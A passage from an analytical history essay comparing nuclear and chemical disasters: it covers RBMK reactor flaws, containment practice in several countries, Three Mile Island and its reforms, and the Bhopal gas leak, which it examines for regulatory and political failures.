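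Reactor physicists compare this number with β, the small share of neutrons that emerge seconds after fission instead of immediately. In an RBMK β is about 0.005, so a complete loss of water would add four to five times β. As long as the reactivity stays well below β, the late neutrons limit how fast the power can grow, and operators or machines have time to react. Above β, the prompt neutrons are enough by themselves. The time the power takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7 is then roughly

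T ≈ Λ / (ρ − β)

where ρ is the reactivity and Λ is the time between neutron generations, about a thousandth of a second in a graphite reactor. If ρ is twice β, T is about 0.2 seconds, and the power would grow about 150-fold in one second. In practice hot fuel absorbs more neutrons, which slows the growth somewhat, but no human operator could respond in time.

The designers' documents stated that the void coefficient was negative. They calculated that a complete loss of water would briefly add 2β and then stop the reaction, so they did not study how to shut the reactor down after a large leak. Measurements at working reactors soon contradicted them. At the first Leningrad unit, the void effect rose from −0.22β with 211 absorbers in the core to +5.1β with 32, and two units at Chernobyl gave almost the same result.

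Malko recounts that by the end of the 1970s experiments had shown how to bring the void effect below β: raise the share of uranium-235 in the fuel to 2.4% and leave about 80 absorbers in the core permanently. The first RBMKs used 1.8% fuel. In 1976 Soviet officials decided to move to 2.0%, which was not enough, and they adopted both measures in full only after Chernobyl. Steinberg's commission attributed the high void coefficient to the wish to extract as much energy as possible from each load of fuel. This is good evidence for the incentives explanation, since engineers had measured the danger and had an affordable remedy, but the industry chose cheaper electricity. It does not show that the country's leaders knew about the choice.

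### Slow rods and a lid that could lift

The RBMK's control rods had a separate fault. Most rods had a 4.5-metre length of graphite below the absorbing part. When operators raised a rod, the graphite kept water, which absorbs far more neutrons than graphite, out of the channel. The core was 7 metres high, so a fully raised rod left 1.25 metres of water above the graphite and the same below it. When the rod started down, the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom before the absorber had gone far into the core. For a few seconds, an emergency shutdown could therefore speed up the reaction in the lower part of the core.

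The danger depended on how many rods were already partly inserted. Calculations made after the accident showed that with the equivalent of 30 rods in the core, a scram reduced reactivity strongly from the start. With 15, the minimum that the operating rules allowed, it reduced reactivity by less than β in the first six seconds. With seven, it increased reactivity for the first eight seconds.

The RBMK's control rods took 18 seconds to insert fully, because they fitted tightly in water-filled channels and the water slowed them. After the Chernobyl accident, Soviet engineers cut this to 12 seconds and added 24 special rods that went in within 2.5 seconds, so a much faster system was possible. A 1965 draft of the RBMK was also safer in several ways than the first units built. It had 68 emergency rods instead of 21, its absorbers were as long as the core, while most of those in the first units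 were 5 metres long, and its fuel was enriched to 2% instead of 1.8%.

The designers avoided sudden shutdowns because an RBMK could supply a large part of a regional grid, and losing it in an instant might black out the region. They designed the system to drop all the rods only if the plant lost its entire power supply, and to reduce power in a controlled way in other emergencies. Steinberg's commission objected that they had judged the emergency system by how well it served the electricity supply, when its purpose was to make the reactor safe.

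Many of the RBMK's pipes ran through strong sealed compartments, from which steam could escape into pools of water and condense. The core had its own enclosure, with a cover weighing 2,000 tonnes. The IAEA advisers wrote that this enclosure could withstand the steam from two channels breaking at once, while the Soviet commission in the same volume warned that more than one break might lift the cover. Either limit was low for a reactor with 1,661 channels. The channels passed through the cover and were welded to it, so if it rose, it would tear the remaining ones apart.

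Before Chernobyl, Soviet specialists presented the many channels as a safety feature. Semenov wrote that with more than 1,000 separate cooling circuits, a serious loss of coolant was "practically impossible". The argument is fair for a single broken tube, which would drain only a small part of the core. But it assumes that one failure will not cause others, and the shared cover made that assumption unsafe. An American delegation in 1970 had noticed the same reasoning throughout the Soviet programme. The delegation wrote, in a report quoted in *Soviet Energy Technologies*, that Soviet designers omitted elaborate backups for accidents they considered virtually impossible.

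### Containment in the West and in the VVER

Americans began building containments partly as a substitute for distance between reactors and the public. In 1950 advisers to the AEC proposed keeping the public out of a circle around each reactor, with a radius in miles equal to 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. For a modern reactor producing 3,000 megawatts of heat, that gives about 17 miles. Power companies could not buy that much land near a city, but they could build closer if the reactor had a containment.

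Western engineers based the strength of the containment on a design-basis accident, the worst accident that a plant must withstand without a large release of radioactive material. For a water-cooled reactor this was usually a complete break of the largest cooling pipe. Engineers calculated the pressure that the escaping steam would create and designed the containment to withstand it with a margin. They also followed the principle of defence in depth, adding further protections in case earlier ones failed. In 1971 the AEC made containment a formal requirement for new American water-cooled power reactors.

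Containment was expensive, so American manufacturers looked for ways to make it smaller. One was to pass the steam released in an accident through a pool of water or over baskets of ice, which condensed it and lowered the pressure. In September 1972 Stephen Hanauer, a senior AEC safety official, proposed that the agency stop approving such designs because they had less margin for error. His colleague Joseph Hendrie found the idea attractive but replied that it "could well be the end of nuclear power", because the industry and the AEC had already accepted the designs so widely. The AEC kept approving them. An agency in a democracy thus also judged how much containment was enough on the basis of cost and earlier commitments, although it required much more than the RBMK's designers provided.

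Soviet engineers used the same concept under the name "maximum possible accident", but they chose a different accident. The first VVERs had to withstand only a limited leak, and planners relied on good equipment and distance from towns. The VVER-440, which the Soviet Union built in numbers and exported, had sealed compartments around its cooling system but no full containment.

Soviet practice then moved towards the Western standard. By 1977, according to Sidorenko's article in *Soviet Atomic Energy Vol. 43, No. 5*, new VVER designs had to cope with a break of the largest pipe, which was 50 centimetres wide in the VVER-440 and 85 in the VVER-1000. The VVER-1000 was to have a sealed shell of reinforced concrete, and the first reactor of this type started up in 1980. Sidorenko explained that stations were becoming more numerous and closer to towns, so distance no longer gave enough protection.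 A simple theory of incentives does not easily explain this change, because the same leaders began to pay for a public good even though they answered to no more people than before.

Soviet planners did not extend containment to the RBMK. A containment for one would have had to enclose a very tall hall, with room for the refuelling machine, and a mass of pipework on both sides. *Channel reactors as an integral part of nuclear power in Russia* describes later Russian designs for channel reactors that do have protective shells, so it was possible. Planners built the first RBMKs on the coast west of Leningrad, the country's second city, rather than reserving the design for remote places. It is uncertain whether a containment would have held at Chernobyl, and Steinberg's commission found that nobody had done enough research to answer the question.

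### Loviisa, CANDU and the reactors without containment

Finland is the closest thing to an experiment. It bought two VVER-440s from the Soviet Union for Loviisa, about 100 kilometres east of Helsinki. Sjoblom and Toivola's *Operations experience in Finland* recounts that during the negotiations of 1967 to 1970, the Finns found that their safety requirements differed from Soviet practice and decided to add a gas-tight containment. The reactor's six horizontal steam generators took up a lot of room, and some components could not have survived an accident inside an ordinary containment. The Finns therefore used an American ice-condenser design, which companies built under licence from Westinghouse. They also bought Western control and safety systems. The first unit started in 1977, and according to Fortum's *History*, the plant now has a licence to run until 2050.

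East Germany and Bulgaria bought VVER-440s without such a containment. The reactor's technology and age therefore cannot explain the difference, and neither can a lack of skill among Soviet engineers. Sjoblom and Toivola praise the generous margins in the Soviet equipment, which put less stress on components and gave operators more time when something went wrong.

Democracy probably contributed to the difference, because Finland had a safety authority that could insist on its own rules. But Finland was also richer than Bulgaria and could buy from other suppliers, as it did when it bought its next two reactors from Sweden. The Soviet Union's allies had much less choice.

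Canada's CANDU reactor shows that a positive void coefficient need not lead to disaster. Its heavy-water coolant and moderator are in separate systems, so a loss of coolant leaves the moderator in place and speeds up the reaction, though by less than in an RBMK. After several shutdown rods failed in 1952 at NRX, a Canadian research reactor, and part of the core melted, Canadian engineers made shutdown independent of everyday control. Later CANDU stations have two separate shutdown systems, one that drops neutron-absorbing rods into the moderator and one that injects a neutron-absorbing liquid. Either can stop the reaction in about two seconds. CANDU reactors also have containments. In the RBMK, the same set of rods had to regulate power, keep the void coefficient within limits and shut the reactor down, and operators could move the rods into positions where they worked poorly for shutdown.

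Britain built its power reactors without containment buildings. They used graphite as the moderator and carbon dioxide as the coolant. Because carbon dioxide is already a gas, it cannot flash into high-pressure steam and fill a building when a pipe breaks. Later reactors enclosed the core and boilers in a thick vessel of prestressed concrete. The engineering argument for omitting containment was reasonable, but it left British plants with fewer barriers than American ones, even after the Windscale fire.

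The American reactor most like the RBMK was the N Reactor at Hanford, which started in 1963 and made plutonium and, later, electricity. It too had water-filled tubes in a block of graphite, and it had no full containment. After an accident, its building would have released the first burst of steam and then filtered the rest. Its chain reaction slowed when it lost water, which made it safer than the RBMK in one important respect.

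| Reactor | Effect of losing coolant | Structure around the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| RBMK, Soviet Union | speeds up once the fuel is partly used | partial, for one or two broken channels |
| VVER-440, Soviet Union and allies | slows down | sealed compartments |
| VVER-440 at Loviisa, Finland | slows down | full containment with ice |
| CANDU, Canada | speeds up | full containment |
| Gas-cooled reactors, Britain | little effect | no containment building |
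| N Reactor, United States | slows down | partial, with filters |

Containment alone therefore does not distinguish Soviet-type states from democracies. The RBMK stands out because it combined three flaws that made each other more dangerous: a strongly positive void coefficient, a slow and faulty shutdown system, and a weak enclosure.

### Who could have refused the RBMK?

The Soviet Union had rules against much of this. It issued general safety provisions for nuclear plants in 1973 and more detailed nuclear safety regulations soon afterwards. A decision of July 1975 stated that the designers of Chernobyl's fourth unit must follow both sets of rules, but they built it to the basic RBMK design, which was older than the rules. American regulators also let some older plants run without meeting every new rule, but construction of the fourth unit began only in 1979.

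Steinberg's commission found that the unit broke nine articles of the detailed regulations. One required an emergency system that could stop the chain reaction quickly and reliably. Another allowed a reactor to speed up as its power rose only if the designers explicitly proved that this was safe, which they had not done. A third required the designers to list every departure from the rules and get permission for it, but they listed none. Steinberg had worked at Chernobyl and may have been inclined to blame the designers more than the operators, but the IAEA's advisers also concluded that the plant fell well short of the standards in force when it was designed.

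Poor tools were partly to blame. The commission pointed out that Soviet computers were badly outdated and that the three-dimensional models needed to predict an RBMK's behaviour became available only shortly before the Chernobyl accident. This explains the early miscalculation better than it does the later inaction. After an accident at Leningrad in 1975, a commission set up by the ministry that designed the reactor called for more work on the emergency system. Scientists at the Kurchatov Institute, which supervised the science, wanted an additional, faster system, but none of the reactors had one before 1986.

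Three supervisory bodies, responsible for public health, industrial equipment and nuclear safety, approved the safety report for Chernobyl's third and fourth units between January and May 1975. Until 1984 the nuclear safety body was a division of the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, the secretive organisation that ran the weapons programme and was responsible for designing the RBMK. An inspector who rejected the reactor would have been overruling his own ministry. The Ministry of Power, which had to run the stations, was in a position somewhat like the Finnish buyer's, but it had orders to add capacity and no other supplier ready to deliver.

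The United States had a similar conflict of interest, because the AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power until January 1975, when Congress's decision to split it took effect and a separate commission took over licensing. But a company that wanted to build a reactor had to go through public hearings, where opponents could question the AEC's engineers, and those who lost could go to court. The N Reactor needed no such licence because it belonged to the government. The arrangement for that reactor was close to the Soviet one, and it did not have a full containment.

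The Council of Ministers gave final approval to Chernobyl's new units in December 1975. The safety report did not list the design's departures from the rules, so the council could not easily learn which rules it broke. Its approval therefore does not prove that Soviet leaders knowingly accepted the danger. But they had left the nuclear inspectors inside the ministry they were supposed to check. The government did not move the inspectors out until 1984, when Chernobyl's fourth unit was already running.

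## Three Mile Island, 1979: a missed warning and the reforms that followed

By 1979 the United States had a regulator separate from the promoters of nuclear power, public licensing hearings and compulsory containment, all of which the Soviet reactor programme lacked. The second reactor at Three Mile Island, near Middletown in Pennsylvania, was licensed under this system and had been in commercial operation for three months. On 28 March 1979 about half of its core melted, after a failure that engineers had already seen at a similar plant in Ohio.

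### How the core lost its water

In a pressurised-water reactor, high pressure keeps the water that passes through the core from boiling. In the steam generators, this water heats a separate supply, the feedwater, which turns to steam and drives the turbine. A tank called the pressuriser keeps the pressure steady with a cushion of steam and has a relief valve on top.

The *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the AEC's successor as regulator, describes the sequence of events. At about 4 a.m. the main feedwater pumps stopped. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, and the relief valve opened to let off pressure. It should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open. The control room's instruments indicated that it was closed, because the panel light showed only whether the valve had received an electrical command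 to close.

Emergency pumps then started automatically to replace the escaping water. The reactor vessel had no water gauge, so the operators watched the level in the pressuriser. Normally a full pressuriser meant water covered the core. But with a leak at the top of the pressuriser, steam forming in the reactor pushed water up towards the hole, and the level rose while the core was losing water. The operators had learned never to let the pressuriser fill completely, because they would lose the steam cushion. They therefore cut back the emergency water. When the main coolant pumps began to vibrate, they switched those off too.

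After about two hours and twenty minutes, a supervisor who had just arrived suspected the valve and closed a second one in the same pipe. By then the top of the core was dry, and the fuel was still producing tens of megawatts of decay heat.

The hot metal tubes around the fuel reacted with steam and gave off hydrogen. That afternoon the hydrogen burned inside the containment and raised the pressure by nearly two atmospheres, in a building designed for about four. The ice-condenser containments that Stephen Hanauer had opposed were designed for only about one. They could withstand somewhat more than that, but after the accident the NRC made their owners install igniters to burn off hydrogen before it could build up. By March 1979 the NRC's chairman was Joseph Hendrie, who had resisted Hanauer's proposal.

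For years, engineers did not know how much fuel had melted. They did not take the top off the reactor vessel until July 1984, and they finished removing the fuel in January 1990.

### The release and the doses

The containment stayed intact, but pipes carried contaminated water into a neighbouring building, and radioactive gas leaked from there. Most of the gas was xenon, which does not collect in the body. The presidential commission on the accident, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, estimated that 13 to 17 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, about one five-hundredth of what Hanford had released in the Green Run.

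The NRC estimates that the two million people in the area received an average of 0.01 millisieverts, about a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. The highest possible dose at the edge of the site was below 1 millisievert, a hundredth of the level at which studies find a significant rise in cancer. Multiplying the average by the population gives a collective dose of 20 person-sieverts. If the risk of fatal cancer is 5% per sievert even at very low doses, that implies about one extra death among the two million, too few for any health study to detect. The NRC has an interest in a reassuring answer, but researchers at Columbia University and the University of Pittsburgh also found negligible effects on physical health.

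### The warning from Davis-Besse

Babcock & Wilcox, which designed the Three Mile Island reactor, had also supplied the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. On 24 September 1977, the same kind of relief valve stuck open there and the operators made the same mistake.

| | Davis-Besse, 1977 | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor power beforehand | 9% | 97% |
| Pressuriser level | rose as the system lost water | rose as the system lost water |
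| Operators' response | cut back emergency water | cut back emergency water |
| Time until they stopped the leak | about 20 minutes | about 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Result | no serious damage | about half the core melted |

Several people recognized the danger. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer, wrote to colleagues that at full power the same event would quite possibly have uncovered the core. He wanted the company to tell its customers when it was safe to cut back the emergency cooling water. Another department worried that his instructions might cause a different problem, and the question was unresolved when the accident happened.

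An NRC official had pointed out in January 1978 that the pressuriser level could mislead operators, but the agency did not pass this on to the plants. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, had reached the same conclusion by calculation and sent his analysis to Babcock & Wilcox. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, pressed his concerns about Davis-Besse for more than a year. He finally got a meeting with two of the five commissioners six days before the accident.

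Nobody had classified the event at Davis-Besse, Three Mile Island's sister plant. Its owner had reported it to the NRC, and the engineers who understood it were free to write about it. But the NRC received thousands of event reports a year and had no office responsible for finding the important ones. GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), which reviewed eight investigations of the accident, found that the NRC had long known of many of the deficiencies involved but, given its strategy, had not considered most of them important. Regulators had concentrated on the standard design-basis accident, the sudden break of a very large pipe, and a small leak seemed much less dangerous.

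Saving money does not explain the failure well either. Babcock & Wilcox needed only to send its customers a letter, while the RBMK's designers would have had to give up some output to make their reactor safer. People were free to pass on a warning, but this did little good because no one was responsible for making sure it arrived.

### Conflicting statements and a partial evacuation

The public heard about the accident within hours, but much of what it heard was wrong. On the first morning, Pennsylvania's lieutenant governor, William Scranton, passed on the owner's assurance that everything was under control. That afternoon he told reporters that the company had given out conflicting information. J. Samuel Walker's history, *Three Mile Island* (2004), uses quotations from successive days as chapter titles, with "The Danger Is Over for People Off Site" for Thursday and "Going to Hell in a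 Handbasket" for Friday.

On Friday a helicopter crew measured a high radiation level directly above one of the plant's vents. Officials at NRC headquarters mistakenly thought the reading had been taken outside the site and recommended an evacuation. Governor Richard Thornburgh first asked people within ten miles to stay indoors, then advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave. Over the weekend some NRC staff feared that hydrogen in the reactor vessel might explode, although the vessel held almost no oxygen for it to burn with.

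The governor advised only a few thousand people to leave, but about 144,000 did. Most of them were in no danger and, with better information, could have stayed home. The villagers near Mayak, by contrast, were in real danger but had no information to act on. American officials handled the emergency badly, but they could not stop people from hearing that something was wrong and deciding for themselves whether to leave.

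### Changes in training, control rooms and reporting

The accident injured nobody, but regulators and companies changed a great deal after it. The NRC stopped issuing new licences until February 1980 while its staff studied the accident. It then required better operator training, clearer instruments and more reliable relief valves. Operators received new emergency procedures that started from symptoms, such as falling pressure, because the old ones had worked only if the crew first identified the accident correctly.

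After the accident, plants had to notify the NRC immediately of significant events, and the agency staffed an operations centre around the clock. It also expanded the resident inspector programme it had begun in 1977, and now has at least two resident inspectors at every plant. Companies had to practise their emergency plans with state and local officials. General Groves had refused to allow such exercises at Hanford during the Second World War.

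The NRC set up an office to analyse operating experience from all plants, the reform that most directly addressed the Davis-Besse failure. Its first director was Carlyle Michelson.

### Why the companies agreed to inspect one another

The power companies also set up their own inspection body in 1979, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its directors later told the NRC that by April and May of that year many in the industry had realised they needed a way to help each other focus on safety. Every company operating a US nuclear power station has belonged to INPO since.

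According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), teams that include engineers borrowed from other companies visit each plant and compare it with standards that often go beyond the law. They give the company a written report and a numerical grade. INPO also collects and circulates accounts of equipment failures, so operators in Pennsylvania should now learn quickly about a stuck valve in Ohio. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* reports that the chief executives meet privately once a year and see all the plants ranked from best to worst.

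INPO does not publish the reports on individual plants, because it relies on confidentiality to get engineers to speak frankly. This fits poorly with the view that publicity makes democracies safe. However, the industry's mutual insurance company can read the reports. INPO can suspend a company that refuses to improve, and suspension would make insurance hard to get. As of 2007, INPO had never needed to suspend a company.

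The companies accepted this arrangement because an accident at any plant threatened all of them. Reliabilityweb calls them "hostages of each other", after the title of Joseph Rees's 1994 book on INPO. Within weeks of the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC had the other Babcock & Wilcox reactors shut down for changes, although their owners had no part in it. A second accident might have turned the public against the whole industry.

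Devanney, in *Why is INPO far more effective than...*, emphasises insurance instead. Under the Price-Anderson Act, which governs liability for nuclear accidents, all reactor owners share the cost of a large claim against any one of them, an arrangement Devanney calls a "suicide pact". Shared liability probably mattered, but in 1979 the law capped each owner's share at $5 million per reactor for one accident, far less than a long shutdown would have cost.

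It also helped that the companies hardly competed. Most American utilities in 1979 had a monopoly in their own territory, so they did not lose customers by telling another company how to run its reactor better. INPO reports that the sharing continued after parts of the industry opened to competition, but by then the members had been working together for years.

INPO credits large gains to the industry's efforts and its own support. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of its possible output and had six automatic scrams a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91% of the maximum, most plants had no automatic scrams, and workers' collective radiation dose had fallen by a factor of seven. These are INPO's own figures, and NRC rules were changing at the same time, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement INPO caused. There may also be a simpler reason the companies cooperated,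 since a reactor that rarely shuts down unexpectedly is both safer and more profitable.

### Did tighter licensing make reactors safer?

American licensing had become much stricter well before the accident. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022) describes how power companies, the AEC and a friendly congressional committee controlled nuclear policy until about 1970. In July 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal court ruled that the AEC must itself assess the environmental effects of each reactor. Licensing stopped for 18 months while the agency complied. From 1972 the AEC held hearings on emergency cooling, which produced 20,000 pages of testimony. It applied the resulting rules even to reactors that already had licences. Congress abolished the committee in 1977. The average review for an operating licence took 21 months before the court ruling and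 82 months for applications made after it.

To test whether the extra scrutiny improved safety, Benson counted the reports of minor safety events that 115 reactors filed between 1984 and 2020. Benson compared reactors in the same year and adjusted for age, size, the builders' experience and state politics. A 1% longer review for an operating licence was associated with 0.4% fewer reported events. At that rate, the increase from 21 to 82 months corresponds to about 42% fewer reported events (3.9^(−0.4) ≈ 0.58, where 3.9 is the ratio of 82 to 21).

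Benson does not claim to have shown that the longer reviews caused the difference. Neither longer reviews for construction permits nor heavier involvement by state governments had the same association with safety. One possible reason the two kinds of review differed is that reviews for operating licences dealt with the procedures and limits of a particular plant, while improvements in basic design usually applied to all new reactors at once. The reports also cover mostly minor events, so the result is weak evidence about core melts. Three Mile Island's second reactor had received its operating licence under the stricter system.

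The same data contain a much larger change, with a typical reactor filing 97% fewer reports in 2020 than in 1984. The reactor's licensing history was already fixed and cannot explain this drop, so most of the improvement probably came from how companies ran their plants.

The added regulation was expensive, but researchers still disagree about how much of the rise in construction costs it caused. Reviews for operating licences ran alongside construction, so five more years of review did not delay a reactor by five years. High interest rates and lower forecasts of demand also led companies to abandon reactors. The clearest waste was at Shoreham on Long Island. The county and state governments argued that nobody could evacuate the island in an emergency, and the finished plant, which had cost about $6 billion, closed without entering commercial operation. Coal supplied some of the electricity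 that cancelled reactors would have produced, and coal smoke kills people every year, so stricter licensing may also have led to deaths.

Opponents of nuclear power deserve some of the credit for the scrutiny. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces the industry's safety culture to protesters who learned enough engineering and law to identify faults in particular plants. A 1979 study by Linda Cohen, summarised by Benson, examined 103 substantive objections to construction permits and found that hearing officers accepted only four major ones. But objections about accident safety were associated with an extra 11 months of review, and Cohen attributed the delays mainly to the NRC staff's own doubts about safety. The protesters had made it harder for the NRC to approve a reactor before resolving those doubts.

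### Lessons the Soviet Union did not use

Soviet engineers also had access to the many published investigations of Three Mile Island. But the IAEA's director general wrote in the foreword to the agency's 1992 report on Chernobyl that the Soviet Union had not acted on the lessons. The lessons he named were the systematic review of operating experience, better training and technical management at the plants, and the design of controls that people can use.

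American secrecy cannot have kept the Soviet Union from making similar reforms. Part of the problem was that the most important one would have required the ministries to tell the staff of every RBMK what had gone wrong at the others, including the 1975 accident at Leningrad. The foreword also criticises poor communication among Soviet designers, operators and regulators. Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC had failed in much the same way before March 1979, but after the accident they had to explain their failure in public.

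## Bhopal, 1984: weak safety enforcement in a poor democracy

The reforms after Three Mile Island took place in a rich country, where regulators could close a plant and power companies could pay for changes. India also had contested elections and a free press, but in 1984 it was far poorer. On the night of 2 to 3 December 1984, a pesticide factory in Bhopal, the capital of the central state of Madhya Pradesh, released about 40 tonnes of poisonous gas and killed thousands of people. Union Carbide India Limited operated the factory. Eckerman and Børsen report in *Corporate and Governmental Responsibilities for Preventing Chemical Disasters* that the American company Union Carbide owned 50.9% of this firm. Indian investors, including the government and banks it controlled, owned the rest.

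### How the tank overheated

The factory made an insecticide called Sevin from methyl isocyanate (MIC), a liquid that boils at 39°C and damages the eyes and lungs. Union Carbide had made Sevin without MIC until 1973, when it switched to a cheaper but more dangerous process. MIC was an intermediate product, so the factory did not need to store much of it, but on 2 December tank 610 held 42 tonnes.

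That evening somewhere between 500 litres and a tonne of water got into the tank. Water and MIC react to form methylamine and carbon dioxide, and the reaction gives off heat:

CH₃NCO + H₂O → CH₃NH₂ + CO₂

Even a tonne of water contains only one molecule for every 13 molecules of MIC in the tank, so this reaction could use up only a small part of the contents. But it warmed the rest enough to start a second reaction, in which MIC molecules join in threes and release much more heat:

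3 CH₃NCO → (CH₃NCO)₃

Iron speeds up this second reaction, and the tank contained iron from corroded steel. The French Ministry for Sustainable Development's *Release of toxic gases in a pesticide plant* (2014) traces the corrosion to the last batch of MIC, which contained 12 to 16% chloroform instead of the normal 0.5%. As the tank grew hotter, the reaction went faster and heated the tank further, a cycle engineers call a runaway reaction. The temperature reached about 200°C, and the pressure forced open the safety valve.

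At 11 p.m. an operator noticed that the pressure in the tank was higher than usual but still within its working range, according to HSE's *Union Carbide India Ltd, Bhopal, India. 3rd December 1984*, a summary by Britain's safety regulator. Workers also smelled methyl isocyanate (MIC), but leaks were so common that staff saw no need to act. By 12:15 a.m. the pressure was rising fast. The plant's internal alarm sounded at about 12:30, but the siren for the town did not sound until 2:00 or 2:30, after most of the gas had escaped. The vapour was heavier than air and drifted along the ground. Many people ran downwind and so stayed in the cloud.

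### Eight safeguards that were off or inadequate

The factory had several defences against such a release. The French ministry and IChemE (1985), the British institution of chemical engineers, describe their condition:

| Safeguard | Purpose | Condition that night |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | keep MIC near 0°C, where it reacts slowly | off since June, with MIC at 15 to 20°C |
| Temperature alarm | warn that a reaction had begun | disconnected, because warm MIC set it off constantly |
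| Nitrogen pressure | keep water and other impurities out | lost since 21 October |
| Spare tank | take MIC from a tank in trouble | already held about a tonne |
| Scrubber | neutralise escaping gas with caustic soda | on standby since 23 October, and too small |
| Flare | burn gas that passed the scrubber | dismantled for repair |
| Water curtain | absorb gas in the open air | reached 10 metres, while gas escaped at about 40 |
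| Public siren | warn the neighbours | sounded at least an hour and a half after the plant alarm |

These safeguards, like Fukushima's generators, failed from a common cause. At Bhopal that cause was largely a shortage of money. The factory was losing about $4 million a year, and in 1983 its managers began a savings programme that cut staff, maintenance and inspections.

Better maintenance might not have been enough. The scrubber could not have handled so much gas even at full strength. Refrigeration would probably have helped most, because cold MIC would have reacted more slowly and given the staff time to act. At Union Carbide's sister plant in Institute, West Virginia, operators never let MIC get warmer than 5°C.

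### Sabotage or a washing accident?

Union Carbide maintains that somebody deliberately put water into the tank, citing an investigation by the consulting firm Arthur D. Little. The most common alternative is that workers washed blocked pipes without inserting a metal disc to stop the water, which leaked through a series of valves into the tank. The company's experts objected that the water would have had to travel more than 120 metres, partly uphill, and that some of the valves proved tight when investigators tested them over a year later. Some former workers and campaigners answer that an improvised connection between two pipes gave the water a shorter route. IChemE counts at least four competing theories.

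The Indian government made it harder to settle whether sabotage caused the disaster. It kept outside investigators, including the company's, away from the site and from important witnesses, and the few interviews took place more than a year later. In answers reprinted in Business Standard's *Don't blame us*, Union Carbide says the Indian authorities know who the saboteur was, but nobody has ever stood trial for sabotage. Mathur and Morehouse argue in *Twice Poisoned Bhopal* that the company was anxious to keep the theory out of court, partly because sabotage by an employee is no defence against liability under Indian law.

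Even if there was sabotage, it would explain only how the water got in, not why the refrigeration was switched off in June or why the scrubber was too small. Jackson Browning, the Union Carbide vice-president responsible for safety, said in 1985 that the company had ruled out almost everything except a deliberate act. But he also admitted that the plant had been breaking safety rules since July 1984.

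### Why the death tolls differ

The state government has confirmed 3,787 deaths, including 2,259 it classed as immediate. The New Indian Express' *42 years on, Bhopal gas tragedy survivors seek justice* (2026) gives a death toll of at least 5,479. Eckerman and Børsen think at least 8,000 people died within days, while Amnesty International's *Bhopal* (2024) puts the total at more than 22,000, including later deaths from the effects of the gas. Broughton's *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (2005) reports that by October 2003 the authorities had awarded compensation to 554,895 injured people and 15,310 surviving relatives of the dead.

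Some of these figures cover only the first days and others cover decades, but even the number of early deaths is uncertain, because police put some bodies into the Narmada river without registering them and many residents fled and never returned. *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* adds that nobody measured people's exposure at the time or organised proper long-term monitoring. Tuberculosis was common in the city, so doctors often could not tell whether gas had caused a particular death years later. Both sides also had money at stake, since a low count reduced what Union Carbide owed and families needed an official link to the gas to receive anything. The high estimates for later deaths are therefore uncertain, but the lowest official count almost certainly leaves out many victims.

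Union Carbide's secrecy made treatment harder. Its doctors compared MIC to tear gas, although research it had sponsored in 1963 described the chemical as highly toxic and life-threatening when inhaled. The company recommended sodium thiosulphate, a cyanide antidote, then withdrew the advice. Scientists still dispute how much cyanide the cloud contained, but Broughton reports that many patients responded well to the antidote.

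### The warnings that reached the chief minister

Phosgene, a poison gas used in making methyl isocyanate (MIC), killed a worker in December 1981. Over the next two months, leaks of MIC and phosgene poisoned about 45 more. In October 1982 gas also reached people outside the factory. Another worker died after inhaling toxic gas in January 1984. The workers' union put up 6,000 posters about the danger, and one of its leaders went on hunger strike at the gate. Management dismissed the union's leaders.

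In May 1982 engineers from Union Carbide in the United States inspected the factory and listed 61 hazards, 30 of them major. They criticised the staff's poor training and the lack of regular checks on instruments and alarms. Yet they found nothing that needed immediate correction, and they did not oppose a plan to shut down the refrigeration. The company inspected its American and European plants every year, but its plants elsewhere only every two years.

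In September 1984 a company survey at Institute described how a water leak could start a runaway reaction in an MIC storage tank. *Rethinking Bhopal* notes that engineers had built the Bhopal factory from the Institute plant's drawings. Union Carbide did not send the survey to Bhopal, much as the warning from Davis-Besse had failed to reach Three Mile Island.

The Bhopal journalist Rajkumar Keswani obtained the 1982 audit and quoted it at length in a series of articles that began that September in *Rapat*, a small Hindi weekly. According to Jaising's *Rajkumar Keswani's warning about a gas tragedy in Bhopal*, Keswani wrote in November to Arjun Singh, the elected chief minister of Madhya Pradesh, and got no reply. In 1984 he repeated the warning in *Jansatta*, a national newspaper, under a headline that placed Bhopal on the edge of a volcano. NDTV reports that Singh told the state assembly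 that he had inspected the plant himself and all was well.

Secrecy therefore cannot explain why the government did nothing, though it may explain why so few residents knew how to protect themselves. Neither the company nor the authorities had told them what MIC was or which way to run.

### Why the government did not act

Madhya Pradesh had about 15 factory inspectors for more than 8,000 factories, and the two responsible for Bhopal were mechanical engineers with little knowledge of chemical hazards. The maximum fine for most breaches of the Factories Act was 2,000 rupees, less than $200, which a company losing millions of dollars a year could ignore.

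The state also wanted the factory to stay. Officials had designated a zone outside the city for dangerous industries, but they let Union Carbide build its MIC unit at the existing site near the railway station. M. N. Buch, an official who asked the company in 1975 to move the plant, was soon moved to another post, though Jaising does not show that this was the reason. Broughton writes that the local government knew about the safety problems but was reluctant to impose costs on a struggling employer. When Union Carbide first wanted to close the factory, which would have removed the danger, the Indian government negotiated to save the jobs.

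The people beside the factory were mostly poor labourers and small traders, and politicians courted their votes. Earlier in 1984 the state government had given squatters legal title to their plots, including some close to the factory. Families could see the benefit of a title deed at once, but they would not have noticed if the factory had kept its MIC tank colder. Leaders who depend on a large winning coalition have little reason to provide safety if voters cannot tell whether they have received it.

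India held a general election in late December 1984, three weeks after the disaster. The Congress party, which governed both the country and Madhya Pradesh, won more than 400 of the 514 seats contested, including all 40 in that state. In March 1985 it won about 250 of the 320 seats in the state assembly, roughly as many as in 1980. Singh briefly returned as chief minister before moving to another office.

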